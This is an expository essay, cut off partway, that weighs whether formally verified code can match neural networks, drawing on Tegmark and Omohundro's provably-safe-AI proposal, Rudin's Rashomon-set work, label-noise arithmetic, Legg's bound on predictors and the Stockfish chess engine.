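# The accuracy–interpretability trade-off and whether verified code can compete with neural networks

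## The proposal to deploy verified code instead of neural networks

The accuracy–interpretability trade-off is the claim that making a machine-learning model understandable to people lowers its accuracy. A bank that scores loan applicants with a dozen written rules can explain each applicant's score. If the claim is right, that bank will make more bad loans than a competitor whose model nobody can read. Most of the debate has been about problems like this, but the claim also matters to a proposal in AI safety. Some researchers want developers to use neural networks only for learning, and then to deploy what the networks have learned as ordinary code, with a mathematical proof that the code behaves as it should. Developers would have much less reason to refuse if the code did the job about as well as the network.

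### Networks, specifications and proofs

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from earlier units by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Engineers choose the layout, and a training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can have around a trillion weights. Anyone with access can look up each weight, but this helps very little in working out the network's method. Researchers therefore call such a network a black box, meaning a model whose computation people cannot follow. An inherently interpretable model is restricted in form from the start so that people can follow it, like a points score that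 a doctor adds up by hand. Attaching a second model to explain a black box afterwards does not make it inherently interpretable, because the computation that produces the answer is still opaque.

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must or must not do. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives one for adding binary numbers. If the program receives two lists of zeros and ones, its output must also consist of zeros and ones and represent the sum of the two input numbers. The programmer may use any method, such as carrying from column to column.

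Verified code is a program that comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. The proof is a chain of logical steps in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. The guarantee covers every input that the specification allows. Testing cannot offer this, because even two 64-digit binary numbers can be paired in 2<sup>128</sup> ways, which is too many to test. Bursuc and colleagues mention Shellshock, a security flaw that went unnoticed for 25 years in Bash, a standard component of Unix systems.

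Verification has stayed rare because writing the proofs takes far more labour than writing the programs. Checking a finished proof takes little work, however, and the checker can be small enough for people to inspect. Lean, a programming language in which people also write proofs, relies on a small trusted core, and de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean* that others can export its proofs and check them independently. A computer can therefore accept a program from an untrusted source if the program comes with a proof that the computer checks before running it. George Necula developed this method, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s.

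### The 2023 proposal

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to apply this arrangement to AI itself. They are concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and about the people who might misuse it. Developers currently train a network towards better behaviour and then test it. Testing can reveal flaws but cannot prove that none remain, and an adversary cleverer than the testers will look for the flaws they missed.

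They support this with Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Computers have a finite number of states, they argue, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. For a finite machine, any true property does have a proof in principle, because one could check every state. But that proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store, so a system can be safe without anyone being able to show it. The argument is therefore weaker than it looks, though it is still true that people facing a capable adversary would rather have a proof than a belief.

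Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are "far too messy" for easy verification, which is a reason to verify code instead of the network itself. Work on much smaller networks gives this view some support. A common property to check is robustness, which means that every input within a small distance of a given one, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels, still receives the right label. Checking this exactly is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) recounts, so the running time of every known exact method grows explosively in the worst cases. *BlockCert* (2025) reports that existing tools provide guarantees for "moderately sized models".

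Their alternative has three steps. AI first discovers algorithms and knowledge, then turns them into proof-carrying code. Finally, a global industry standard requires powerful hardware and operating systems to run only code whose proof is valid. They expect neural networks to help with the discovery, the programming and the search for proofs, but generally not to be the systems that are deployed, a view they call controversial.

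People would keep control of the specification, with AI assistance. They would need to understand only the specification and the checker, not the code or the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the proof language Metamath that is about 300 lines of Python. When they wrote, the hard parts were producing the code and the proof. Human experts had produced both for whole operating systems, such as the seL4 microkernel, but only with enormous effort.

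The code could be model-written, meaning that an AI model writes an ordinary program to do a task and no one has to read the model's internals. It could also be distilled, meaning that researchers or another AI study a trained network's internals, work out which algorithm it runs and write that algorithm as a program. Working out the algorithm is called mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark and Omohundro see a difficulty with relying on a model to write out its own knowledge. Humans are the only species that does this fairly well, so they think the ability may arrive only with AGI, which some researchers would consider too late.

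In a talk that December, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) demonstrated the distilling route on a toy problem. His group trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automated procedure then analyzed the network and produced a Python program that did the same. The group proved in Dafny, a language built for verification, that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

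### What Tegmark proposed in 2025

Two years later, Tegmark (2025) put the proposal more bluntly in *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk given that November. He asked researchers not to deploy the most powerful future networks, but to use them to learn new algorithms and knowledge and then extract these into formally verified software. He said that if Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the method as code and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer.

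The proposal now relied more on models writing code themselves. Tegmark conjectured that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge. He used the term vericoding for an AI model writing both a program and the proof that it meets a given specification. He also had results from a study by Bursuc and colleagues, himself included, which gave off-the-shelf language models thousands of specifications and, for most tasks, five attempts each. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verification tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean. On the easier job of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

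These rates are encouraging evidence about proofs but weaker evidence that verified code can replace neural networks. The specifications came from programming exercises, the documentation of mathematical software and earlier verification benchmarks, and most tasks asked for a single function. Human programmers already know how to write nearly all of this code. Tegmark wants to extract knowledge that they do not know how to write as code. His rocket example does not settle whether that can be done, since the physics of rockets already fits into equations. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of tasks on which machine learning beats any hand-written program were translation, image generation and chatbots.

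The largest project to follow, Signal Shot, also begins with software that people wrote. The messaging service Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, announced it in April 2026 to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust implementation. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) described a process at that point in which humans write the specifications, coding agents can write proofs, Lean checks them, and humans review the proofs for readability. The abstract of Tegmark's September talk, *Neural network interpretability* (2026), still lists getting AI systems to "self-export" what they have learned into verified code as "the ultimate interpretability challenge".

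### The four premises

The case for deploying code in place of networks needs four premises:

1. A neural network's advantage lies in learning, and not in running once the learning is over.
2. People or AI systems can put what the network has learned into code.
3. The code performs about as well as the network.
4. Developers will therefore adopt the code, or governments can make them.

Tegmark and Omohundro support their claim about learning with a reason that most specialists would accept. A network's error changes smoothly as its weights change, so a training procedure can calculate, for every weight at once, which direction lowers the error and take a small step that way. Python programs have no equivalent, because changing one character may break everything, so a search has to look through an exponentially large set of separate candidates. This advantage applies only during training.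 Afterwards, the network is one massively parallel computation among others, and they hold that traditional software can be similarly efficient, but they offer no measurements to support this.

According to the proposal, if verified software replicates what the networks do, "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit". The surrounding passage is mostly about computational efficiency, but performance can also mean the quality of the answers. Researchers use the term fidelity for how closely a program matches the network. With perfect fidelity, the program's answers are as good as the network's by definition, so the claim depends entirely on whether such a program can be extracted. It is still unclear what happens to quality when the match is only approximate, or when the code must be simplified before anyone can prove anything about it.

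Evidence on inherently interpretable models bears on this third premise because it measures how much accuracy people lose by restricting a model's form. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known defender of the view that there is often no loss. Tegmark and Omohundro cite networks' weakness at low-dimensional interpolation (estimating a function of only a few inputs between known points) and do not cite Rudin.

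Their source, *Precision Machine Learning* (Michaud, Liu and Tegmark, 2022), compares networks with a classical method, linear simplex interpolation. This method joins neighbouring data points into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and lays a flat surface over each. The networks in this comparison also build their answers from flat pieces, and both methods had the same data and number of parameters. The classical method was more accurate on functions of one or two inputs, but the networks could overtake it on functions of more inputs.

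The reason is how fast the errors shrink. With $N$ parameters and $d$ inputs, the error of simplex interpolation falls as $N^{-2/d}$, so halving the error takes $2^{d/2}$ times as many parameters: twice as many for two inputs, eight times as many for six. The networks' errors often shrank, at least early on, as if $d$ were 2, regardless of the number of inputs. Michaud and colleagues think that the networks learn to break a formula into smaller steps, such as computing $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with two multiplications of two numbers each. *Interpolating amplitudes* (2024), a later comparison on functions from particle physics, reported similar results. Networks beat the other methods at low to medium precision on four functions and fell behind on the only one with two inputs.

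This is poor support for the performance premise. Images and text have thousands of inputs, and the result favours networks when there are many inputs. The result also concerns learning, since both methods were fitting data. The network lost on the one-input function only because training failed to find weights that would have matched the classical method, which is not evidence of how well a finished algorithm runs as ordinary code. The premise may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

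Tegmark and Omohundro do not rely on goodwill alone to get their scheme adopted. They compare it to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy a regulator before it sells, except that the hardware would do the enforcing. In his December 2023 talk, Tegmark proposed outlawing AGI that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds. The two also accept that safety may be expensive, asking whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion in a world economy of $105 trillion. A large loss of performance, part of what safety researchers call the alignment tax, would therefore not refute the proposal, but it would mean compelling developers to adopt the scheme rather than persuading them.

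All four premises take the specification for granted, and some critics see this as the first problem. Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, grants that one can specify a chess player, because the rules of chess define its whole world. But nobody knows how to write "humans should not be killed" in formal terms, or even how to refer to a human. A proof also covers only its model of the system. Mayer imagines a program that is proved to halt within a day, but exploits a bug in the operating system to rewrite itself into one that does not. He also asks how one could prove that a program adds correctly without already having addition. The specification from Bursuc and colleagues supports his point, because it uses the proof language's own addition to define the right answer. Tegmark and Omohundro propose starting with requirements that are easy to specify, such as that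 nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. This is a sensible place to start, but it postpones the problem of specifying chatbots.

### Understandable, written as code, verified

Discussions of the proposal tend to conflate three properties that a model may have. It may be understandable, meaning that people can follow how it reaches its answers. It may be written as code, meaning an ordinary program in a language like Python. It may be verified, meaning that a machine-checked proof shows it meets some specification.

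Code can be easy to verify even when it is too large for a person to understand. A decision tree, for example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an applicant earns more than a certain sum, and ends at a leaf that holds an answer, such as a score. It converts directly into nested if-statements. If a balanced tree has a million leaves, a person can follow any single decision, because it takes only about 20 questions, but cannot understand the whole tree or notice a rule somewhere in it that makes no sense. A computer can still prove that the score never exceeds 100 by checking each leaf once. It can also prove that a higher income never lowers the score by comparing pairs of leaves, at most about 500 billion of them, which is slow but feasible.

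A neural network's weights can be written out as a Python program, with a long table of numbers followed by the instructions for multiplying and adding them. This is formally code, but it is as opaque as the network. It is easy to prove that the program always finishes and returns a list of the right length, but much harder to prove the facts that matter. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) assembles 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single functions to whole small networks, as a test for ordinary software verifiers, after earlier attempts with such tools had given mixed results. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so a proof about the real program must also account for small rounding errors that may build up.

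A cryptographic hash function technically meets the definition of an understandable model but doesn't give people the insight they want from one. It turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter of the file makes the fingerprint unrecognizably different. The widely used SHA-256 takes about a page of code, and each line does something elementary, such as shifting digits or adding two numbers. A patient reader can carry out the computation by hand. But they won't see why a file gives a particular fingerprint, or be able to guess the fingerprint of the next file, because the designers set out to prevent that.

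A program is always verified against a particular specification, which may not include the property its users rely on. Engineers can prove that a cryptographic program computes what the published standard prescribes, and Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes such work in Lean on the cryptographic library behind Windows and Azure. But users of a hash function rely on it being infeasible for an attacker to find two files with the same fingerprint. Nobody has proved this of SHA-256, and confidence in it comes from years of failed attacks.

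So evidence about one property does not necessarily carry over to the others. A study can find that a small readable model is as accurate as a black box without proving that either meets a specification. If readable models turned out to be much less accurate, verified code might still compete, because Tegmark and Omohundro do not ask people to understand the code. Programs that divide into small parts with clear purposes are easier to read and also easier to prove correct, since a prover can take the parts one at a time. But code that is hard to read can also be proved correct. Tegmark's 2026 slides include a piece of arithmetic code from Signal's cryptography, written for speed, whose correctness is hard to see by reading it, and his collaborators have proved it correct in Lean.

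### The accuracy cost

The size of the trade-off needs a definition that does not depend on who trained which model how well. Let $R(f)$ be the expected error of a model $f$ on new cases of a task, let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all models under consideration, and let $\mathcal{S}$ be the part of $\mathcal{H}$ that satisfies some restriction. The accuracy cost of the restriction is

$$C(\mathcal{S}) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{S}} R(f) \; - \; \min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} R(f),$$

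the lowest expected error within the restricted class minus the lowest expected error without the restriction. It can never be negative, because every model in $\mathcal{S}$ is also available in $\mathcal{H}$. Michaud and colleagues call the lowest expected error within a class its architecture error, so the accuracy cost is the difference between two architecture errors.

Under this definition, the loss in accuracy depends on the exact restriction. Requiring a model to be written as code loses no accuracy, because a neural network can itself be printed out as code. Requiring a decision tree loses almost no accuracy if the tree can grow without limit, because a large enough tree can approximate almost any function. The loss matters only when size is limited, and then it depends on the limit. Verified code is restricted to programs that meet the specification and for which somebody can find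 a proof, and no study of interpretable models has measured how much accuracy that restriction loses.

Nobody can observe the two minimums directly. Researchers train one model of each kind and compare them, and a trained model is worse than the best in its class for two reasons: it learned from a limited sample, and the training procedure may have stopped short of the best fit. Writing $e_{\mathcal{S}}$ and $e_{\mathcal{H}}$ for this extra error in the restricted and the unrestricted model,

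$$\text{measured gap} = C(\mathcal{S}) + e_{\mathcal{S}} - e_{\mathcal{H}}.$$

Suppose the best possible model for a task errs on 10% of cases and the best interpretable one on 11%. Requiring interpretability then raises the lowest attainable error by one percentage point. If training on a modest sample yields a network that errs on 12% and an interpretable model that errs on 11.5%, the interpretable model is half a point more accurate, although the gap between the best possible models is still one point. The interpolation experiments are an example. A sufficiently large network of the type Michaud and colleagues used can express every function that simplex interpolation produces, so using only those functions cannot lower the best attainable error. Simplex interpolation was still more accurate than the networks on problems with one or two inputs.

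For a hospital with a few thousand patient records, the measured gap is the right basis for choosing a model, because the hospital can only choose among models it can train. Applying that result to systems with far more data is riskier. The extra error from limited samples shrinks as data grows, and so does any advantage a simple model had because the sample was small.

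## When a simple model can match a complex one

The statistician Leo Breiman thought that accuracy required complexity. In a 2001 paper he gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and he called this conflict the Occam dilemma. In the same paper, he observed that for many datasets, a large number of very different models reach almost the same lowest error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of one crime. Cynthia Rudin and her collaborators have since used this observation to argue against his view. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the effect and the dilemma do not generally occur together, because if a problem has many good models, some of them are likely to be simple.

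### Many good models

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, made the idea precise. Write $\hat{R}(f)$ for the error of a model $f$ on the training data. The Rashomon set contains every model whose training error is within a small margin $\theta$ of the best:

$$\{\, f \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{R}(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{H}} \hat{R}(g) + \theta \,\}.$$

With $\theta = 0.01$, the Rashomon set contains all models whose training error is within one percentage point of the best model's. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in $\mathcal{H}$ that belong to the set. The definition also works with $R(f)$, the expected error on new cases, in place of the training error. If this version of the set contains even one model from the restricted class $\mathcal{S}$, then the accuracy cost $C(\mathcal{S})$ is at most $\theta$.

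Semenova, Rudin and Parr start with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. Suppose there are 100,000 complex models and 1% of them are good. Each random draw misses the good ones with probability 0.99, so 526 draws all miss with probability of about 0.5%. If we allow another 0.5% for the chance that the data are unrepresentative, a simple class of 526 models matches the complex class with 99% confidence. If 5% of the complex models are good, 104 draws are enough, and if only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. The three acknowledge that nobody picks simple models this way. For example, trees with at most seven leaves are a special subset of all trees, not a random sample.

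Their more realistic argument uses the distance between models, meaning how much their outputs differ on average. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance $\delta$, and that error changes smoothly, so that similar models have similar errors. One can then fit as many non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ as possible inside the Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one. Each ball contains a simple model, so a larger Rashomon set, which has room for more balls, guarantees more simple models.

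The argument depends largely on the assumption about distance. If moving a distance $\delta$ changes the error by at most $K\delta$, for some constant $K$, then the best complex model has a simple neighbour whose error is at most $K\delta$ higher, however small the Rashomon set is. So if simple models can approximate complex ones very closely, using a simple model loses little accuracy on any problem. The size of the set matters when the approximation is looser. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, think the assumption is reasonable for tabular data, because a shallow tree can approximate a deeper one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr are more cautious, and admit that most of their conditions are hard to check on real problems.

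One of the approximation results that they list suggests where the assumption would fail. It concerns models that divide the input space into $N$ boxes on a fixed grid and give one constant answer per box, much as a tree gives one answer per leaf. As with simplex interpolation, the number of pieces needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For reasonably smooth functions of $d$ inputs, halving the guaranteed error takes $2^d$ times as many boxes, a factor with 302 digits when there are a thousand inputs. A tree whose cuts are fitted to the data does far better when only a few inputs matter. This is common in tables, where a column such as income is meaningful on its own. No single pixel in a photograph carries much information, so a small tree, which tests only a few pixels, gets little information about the image.

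Measuring a Rashomon set is impractical for most classes of models, but comparing the scores of standard methods can hint at its size. Semenova and colleagues found that when the set was large, most standard methods scored about the same, and accurate simple models existed too. They advise practitioners to run several standard methods first, and to look for a simple model if the scores are close. They also tried models of increasing complexity on 52 public datasets, using deeper trees for 38 and higher-degree polynomials for the other 14. The lowest training error fell at first while the Rashomon ratio stayed roughly level or rose. Then the error levelled off and the ratio began to fall, because most of the newly available models were bad. This pattern appeared in all 52 datasets, and extra complexity helped very little once the error had levelled off. The datasets came from a repository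 of mostly tabular data, so the pattern may not hold for images or text.

### Finding the simple model

A good simple model may exist but take too much computation to find. For several kinds of interpretable model, finding the best small one is NP-hard.

Breiman's B for prediction shows how easily people confuse whether an accurate tree exists with whether a program can find it. He was grading CART, the tree-building program that he and three colleagues had published in 1984. CART picks the question that best separates the cases, splits them, and repeats the procedure on each part, without ever reconsidering an earlier choice. Suppose a machine fails exactly when one of two valves is open and the other is closed, and each valve is independently open half the time. Knowing the state of only one valve doesn't help predict failure, since the machine fails half the time either way. CART therefore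 gains nothing by splitting on either valve first, although a tree that uses both is always right.

Considering whole trees avoids this trap, but there are very many of them. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, there are about a million trees that test two inputs per case, 90 trillion that test three, and $7 \times 10^{29}$ that test four. Modern algorithms rule out most candidates without examining them. Rudin and colleagues report one that took 8.1 seconds on a credit dataset to find a seven-leaf tree about as accurate as the best black boxes. Another algorithm lists every small tree in the Rashomon set. Comparisons show that CART rarely produces one of these trees, even over many runs on resampled data. Part of the trade-off that Breiman saw was therefore a weakness of 1980s software. As Rudin points out, he treated CART's performance as that of decision trees in general.

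These successes involve models that fit on a sheet of paper. Nobody has a comparable search procedure for programs of several thousand lines, and the existence argument does not provide one. For code, the practical question is how well a trained network or a language model can guide the search.

### What noise does to the gap

Rashomon sets are often large for data about people, and Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace this to noise in the labels, meaning recorded outcomes that are partly random or simply wrong. The basic effect takes one line of algebra. Take a yes-or-no task, and suppose that chance flips each recorded answer with probability $p$, independently of everything else. Consider a rule that gives the noise-free answer on a fraction $a$ of cases. It agrees with the record when the rule is right and the record intact, which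 has probability $a(1-p)$. It also agrees when the rule is wrong and the record is wrong too, which has probability $(1-a)p$. Its measured accuracy is therefore

$$a(1-p) + (1-a)p = p + a(1-2p).$$

Since the first $p$ is the same for every rule, the difference between two rules shrinks by the factor $1-2p$. Compare a perfect rule with one that is right on 90% of cases:

| Share of flipped labels | Perfect rule scores | 90% rule scores | Measured gap |
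|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| 1% | 99% | 89.2% | 9.8 points |
| 8% | 92% | 83.6% | 8.4 points |
| 30% | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| 38.5% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 2.3 points |

The rows for 8% and 38.5% are the ends of the range of label noise that Semenova and colleagues cite for real datasets. A smaller gap is also harder to detect. In this example, detecting the gap with the same confidence takes about six and a half times as many test cases at 30% noise as at 1%.

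Noise can either hide a simple rule's extra errors or actually reduce them, depending on where it comes from. If clerks mistype diagnoses, a rule that misdiagnoses ten patients in a hundred still does so, even if the faulty records show it only four points behind the perfect rule. But some outcomes are themselves random. Whether a released prisoner commits a crime within two years may depend on whether he happens to find a job. Even the best rule can then only predict the more likely outcome, and the simpler rule really does get only four more predictions in a hundred wrong.

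Noise in real data is also uneven, so the measured gap between a simple and a complex model depends on how noisy the cases are where they disagree. The gap nearly disappears if the complex model is better only on cases whose outcomes are close to random. Its advantage can survive in a dataset that is noisy on average if it comes from a few clear-cut cases, such as a rare disease with an unmistakable blood test.

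Semenova and colleagues add a second effect, which comes from limited data. Noise raises the variance of a model's errors, so training error becomes a poorer guide to error on new cases. An analyst who tests models on data held back from training sees the complex ones do worse and switches to simpler ones. A larger share of models in the simpler class is close to the best, so an even simpler one is more likely to be good enough. The researchers tested parts of this process by adding noise to real datasets. On four datasets, the tree depth that worked best on held-back data fell as noise increased. On 12 datasets, with up to a quarter of the labels flipped, the number of good small trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets rests more on such experiments than on tight theorems, and that their classification results count only right and wrong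 answers.

In the measured gap, this second effect acts on $e_{\mathcal{H}}$, the unrestricted model's extra error, so it fades as data grows. The factor $1-2p$ does not depend on the amount of data, so a company with billions of examples can rely only on this factor.

Rudin and colleagues expect a trade-off when code is distilled from an existing network, even on problems where a simple model fitted to the original data would have none. They observe that Rashomon sets become extremely small when a complicated function generates the labels without noise. A network's outputs are labels of this kind, because it computes the same output every time for the same input. Low fidelity may still be acceptable if the task is noisy. Suppose that the less likely outcome occurs with probability $p = 0.3$, that a network always predicts the more likely one, and that a program agrees with the network on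 90% of cases. The program loses ten points of fidelity but only four points of accuracy. With $p = 0.01$, it would lose nearly ten points of accuracy. On a noisy task, then, it may be better to fit code to the data than to copy the network.

### Which tasks are noisy

Rudin learned from the New York power grid that a simple model can match a complex one. From 2007, her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and from cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods gave no improvement over logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. The power engineers could also read the simple model, and their comments helped the team correct the data. Rudin and her collaborators put criminal recidivism, loan default and many medical predictions in the same category. She separates these from vision and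 language, where enormous neural networks dominate. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, so models can keep improving until they are nearly perfect.

The division is useful, but noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for simple models to do well. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has almost no label noise, yet nearly every method succeeds on it because the ten digits are easy to tell apart. Predicting the next word in a text is very noisy, since dozens of words could follow "She opened the", yet larger language models do it better than smaller ones. This is because they train on trillions of words and developers score the probabilities they assign, not just their single best guess. With that much text the noise averages out, and small gains in prediction add up to abilities that people want, such as translation. Noise helps a simple model compete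 only if that model can get close to the best possible predictions.

Most of the work people want from AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, is closer to vision than to parole decisions because the result is clearly right or wrong. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a payment either reaches the right account or does not. Small differences in accuracy also compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without error in 37% of attempts. At 98% per step, it does so in 13%, a drop of almost two thirds.

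### A lower bound on the length of predictors

Where noise is low, whether a simple model can match a complex one depends on whether the task has a short rule. Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a limit on this. He used description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself.

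In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor that considers every program that could have generated the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It is elegant and fully general, but no computer can run it. Some researchers hoped it would lead them to a computable predictor that was nearly as general and still simple. Legg showed that no computable predictor can be both.

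The proof is short. A predictor reads a sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next digit, and it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Take any computable predictor with a description length of $k$ bits. Now write a program that asks the predictor for its guess, outputs the opposite digit, and repeats this forever. The predictor is wrong about the resulting sequence at every step. But the program consists of the predictor plus a few fixed instructions, say $c$ bits of them, so the sequence has a description length of at most $k + c$. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a description length of up to $n$ must avoid this fate, and so

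$$k > n - c.$$

A predictor must be about as complex as the most complex sequences it can learn. More data does not help with a sequence that is too complex, because the predictor never stops making mistakes on it.

Legg also showed that nobody can prove the full generality of a very general predictor. His argument uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a formal system can establish high description lengths only up to a fixed limit, roughly the complexity of the system's own axioms. A proof that a predictor learns all sequences up to complexity $n$ would also prove that the predictor's description length exceeds $n - c$ for some constant $c$, which is impossible when $n$ is large. This rules out some specifications for verified code, such as one requiring a program to learn any pattern of up to a gigabyte, but it does not affect specifications about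 what a program must never do.

Legg's bound is weaker evidence against readable code than it may appear. The sequence in the proof is constructed to defeat one particular predictor, and real data is not. The patterns that a translator or a coding assistant has to handle may be much simpler than this worst case. The bound also concerns length, not opacity, and something with a long description, such as a telephone directory, can still be easy to read.

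### Facts and skills

A large language model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, the same as a program with 3.5 billion lines of 40 characters. This is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description of what the model computes. Engineers can often round the weights to half a byte each with little loss, which leaves 35 gigabytes, and some of that is surely redundant. Nobody knows the true figure, and no general method exists for computing a shortest description.

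How serious a problem this is for the proposal depends on what a model's weights store. Some of them store facts, such as the boiling point of ethanol or the date of a treaty. At a hundred bytes per fact, a hundred million facts fit into a ten-gigabyte table. People can read and correct any row, and a programmer can prove that a lookup always returns the row stored in the table, though not that the row is true. If most of the weights store facts, a far smaller program with a large table might replace the model. Legg's bound would not rule this out, because it counts the table as part of the predictor.

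Skills are harder than facts to move out of a network. People recognize that "great, another meeting" is a complaint, but they cannot write down the rule they use. The skill may be a compact method that nobody has found, or it may be millions of small regularities and exceptions that cannot be summarized more briefly. In the second case, code that reproduces it would be about as long as the network and not much easier to follow. Using a table of facts also takes skill. To answer whether someone's great-great-grandfather could have met Napoleon, a program must work out which dates to look up and what would count as a possible meeting. There is no accepted estimate of how a large model's weights divide between facts and skills.

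### Learning a function and running it

The first premise of the case for verified code is that a neural network, in Tegmark and Omohundro's words, "helps for learning, not for execution."

Printing out the weights turns any network into ordinary code that needs the same amount of compute. But the proposal depends on a stronger claim, that another program can compute the learned function about as fast in a form that provers can analyze. Successful training doesn't guarantee that such a program exists, because the learned function may have no shorter form.

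A counting argument shows why there can be no general guarantee that a simple model will match a complex one. There are $2^n$ files of $n$ bits, but fewer than $2^{n-9}$ programs that are at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one file in 500 can be produced by such a program. Trained weights are not arbitrary files, since training picks up regularities, and some networks do have short equivalents. Tegmark's network for binary addition is an example, though the algorithm for addition was already known. We have to check case by case whether a network has a short equivalent. The interpolation result that Tegmark and Omohundro cite does not settle this, because it compares ways of fitting data.

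A short program can also be too slow to use. A program that plays perfect chess would fit on a few pages. It lists the legal moves, tries each one, tries every reply, continues to the end of every possible game, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. Proving it correct would be manageable, but there are far more possible chess games than atoms in the observable universe, so the program would never finish choosing its first move. Similarly, the weights of a network that learned chess only by playing against itself have a short description, consisting of the rules, the training program and the starting random numbers, but running that description means repeating the entire training. A network may be useful mainly because it quickly approximates something that is easy to define but slow to compute.

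### The chess engine Stockfish

Chess also offers something close to a natural experiment. A chess engine looks ahead through many possible continuations and uses an evaluation function to score the positions where it stops looking. Stockfish, a free engine that has long been among the strongest in the world, began in 2008 with a handwritten evaluation function. This function added up points for material, mobility, king safety, advanced pawns and much else. From 2013, volunteers' computers tested proposed changes over thousands of games, and the developers kept the changes that worked. Conditions for handwritten code could hardly have been better, because the rules are exact, game results contain no label noise, feedback is almost unlimited, and developers could draw on centuries of human expertise.

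In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network that could do the same job. Yu Nasu had designed this type of network in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. For each player it takes 41,024 yes-or-no inputs, most of which record whether the king is on one particular square while some other piece is on another. These inputs connect to 256 units, so the first layer has about 10.5 million weights and the file is roughly 20 megabytes. A move changes only a few inputs, so the engine can update the previous result instead of starting again, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. The developers trained the early versions on the scores that Stockfish itself gave to millions of positions after looking some moves ahead, so the network learned to estimate without searching what the handwritten rules would conclude after a search.

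Stockfish's neural network beat the rules used to train it. In the developers' published test of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won about 24,200, lost about 8,500 and drew the rest. It scored 63% against the old version, a lead of 93 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. The network took longer to evaluate each position, so the engine won despite examining fewer of them. Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, was the first official version to include the network.

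For a while, Stockfish still used its handwritten evaluation in lopsided positions, where a quick, rough score was good enough. Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024, removed it and used a second, smaller network for those positions instead. By then, both evaluations had been in the same public source code for more than three years. Anyone could have studied the network to improve the handwritten rules, but any attempts to do so did not improve them enough to keep them in the engine.

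This is evidence against the stronger form of the first premise. The network kept its advantage after training, since the games compared finished evaluation functions running on the same hardware. But the result does not rule out a readable evaluation that does as well. Volunteers moved their effort to the network once it was ahead, few people had a reason to extract rules from it, and in 2020 no language model could write a serious replacement. The search and the code that generates legal moves are still ordinary software, and a programmer could prove, without knowing anything about the weights, that Stockfish never plays an illegal move.

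How much the loss matters also depends on the user. Stockfish with its handwritten evaluation was already far stronger than any human player, so someone who wants an opponent or a tutor would not notice the missing 93 points. They would matter to a developer entering it in a tournament against other engines.

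## Prediction from tables of data

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, so her claim allows for a trade-off on some problems. She says complex models often have no significant advantage over much simpler ones, "particularly when the data are structured" and the features (the model's inputs) already make sense to people. Such data usually come as a table, with a row for each patient or loan applicant and a column for each fact about them, such as age or income.

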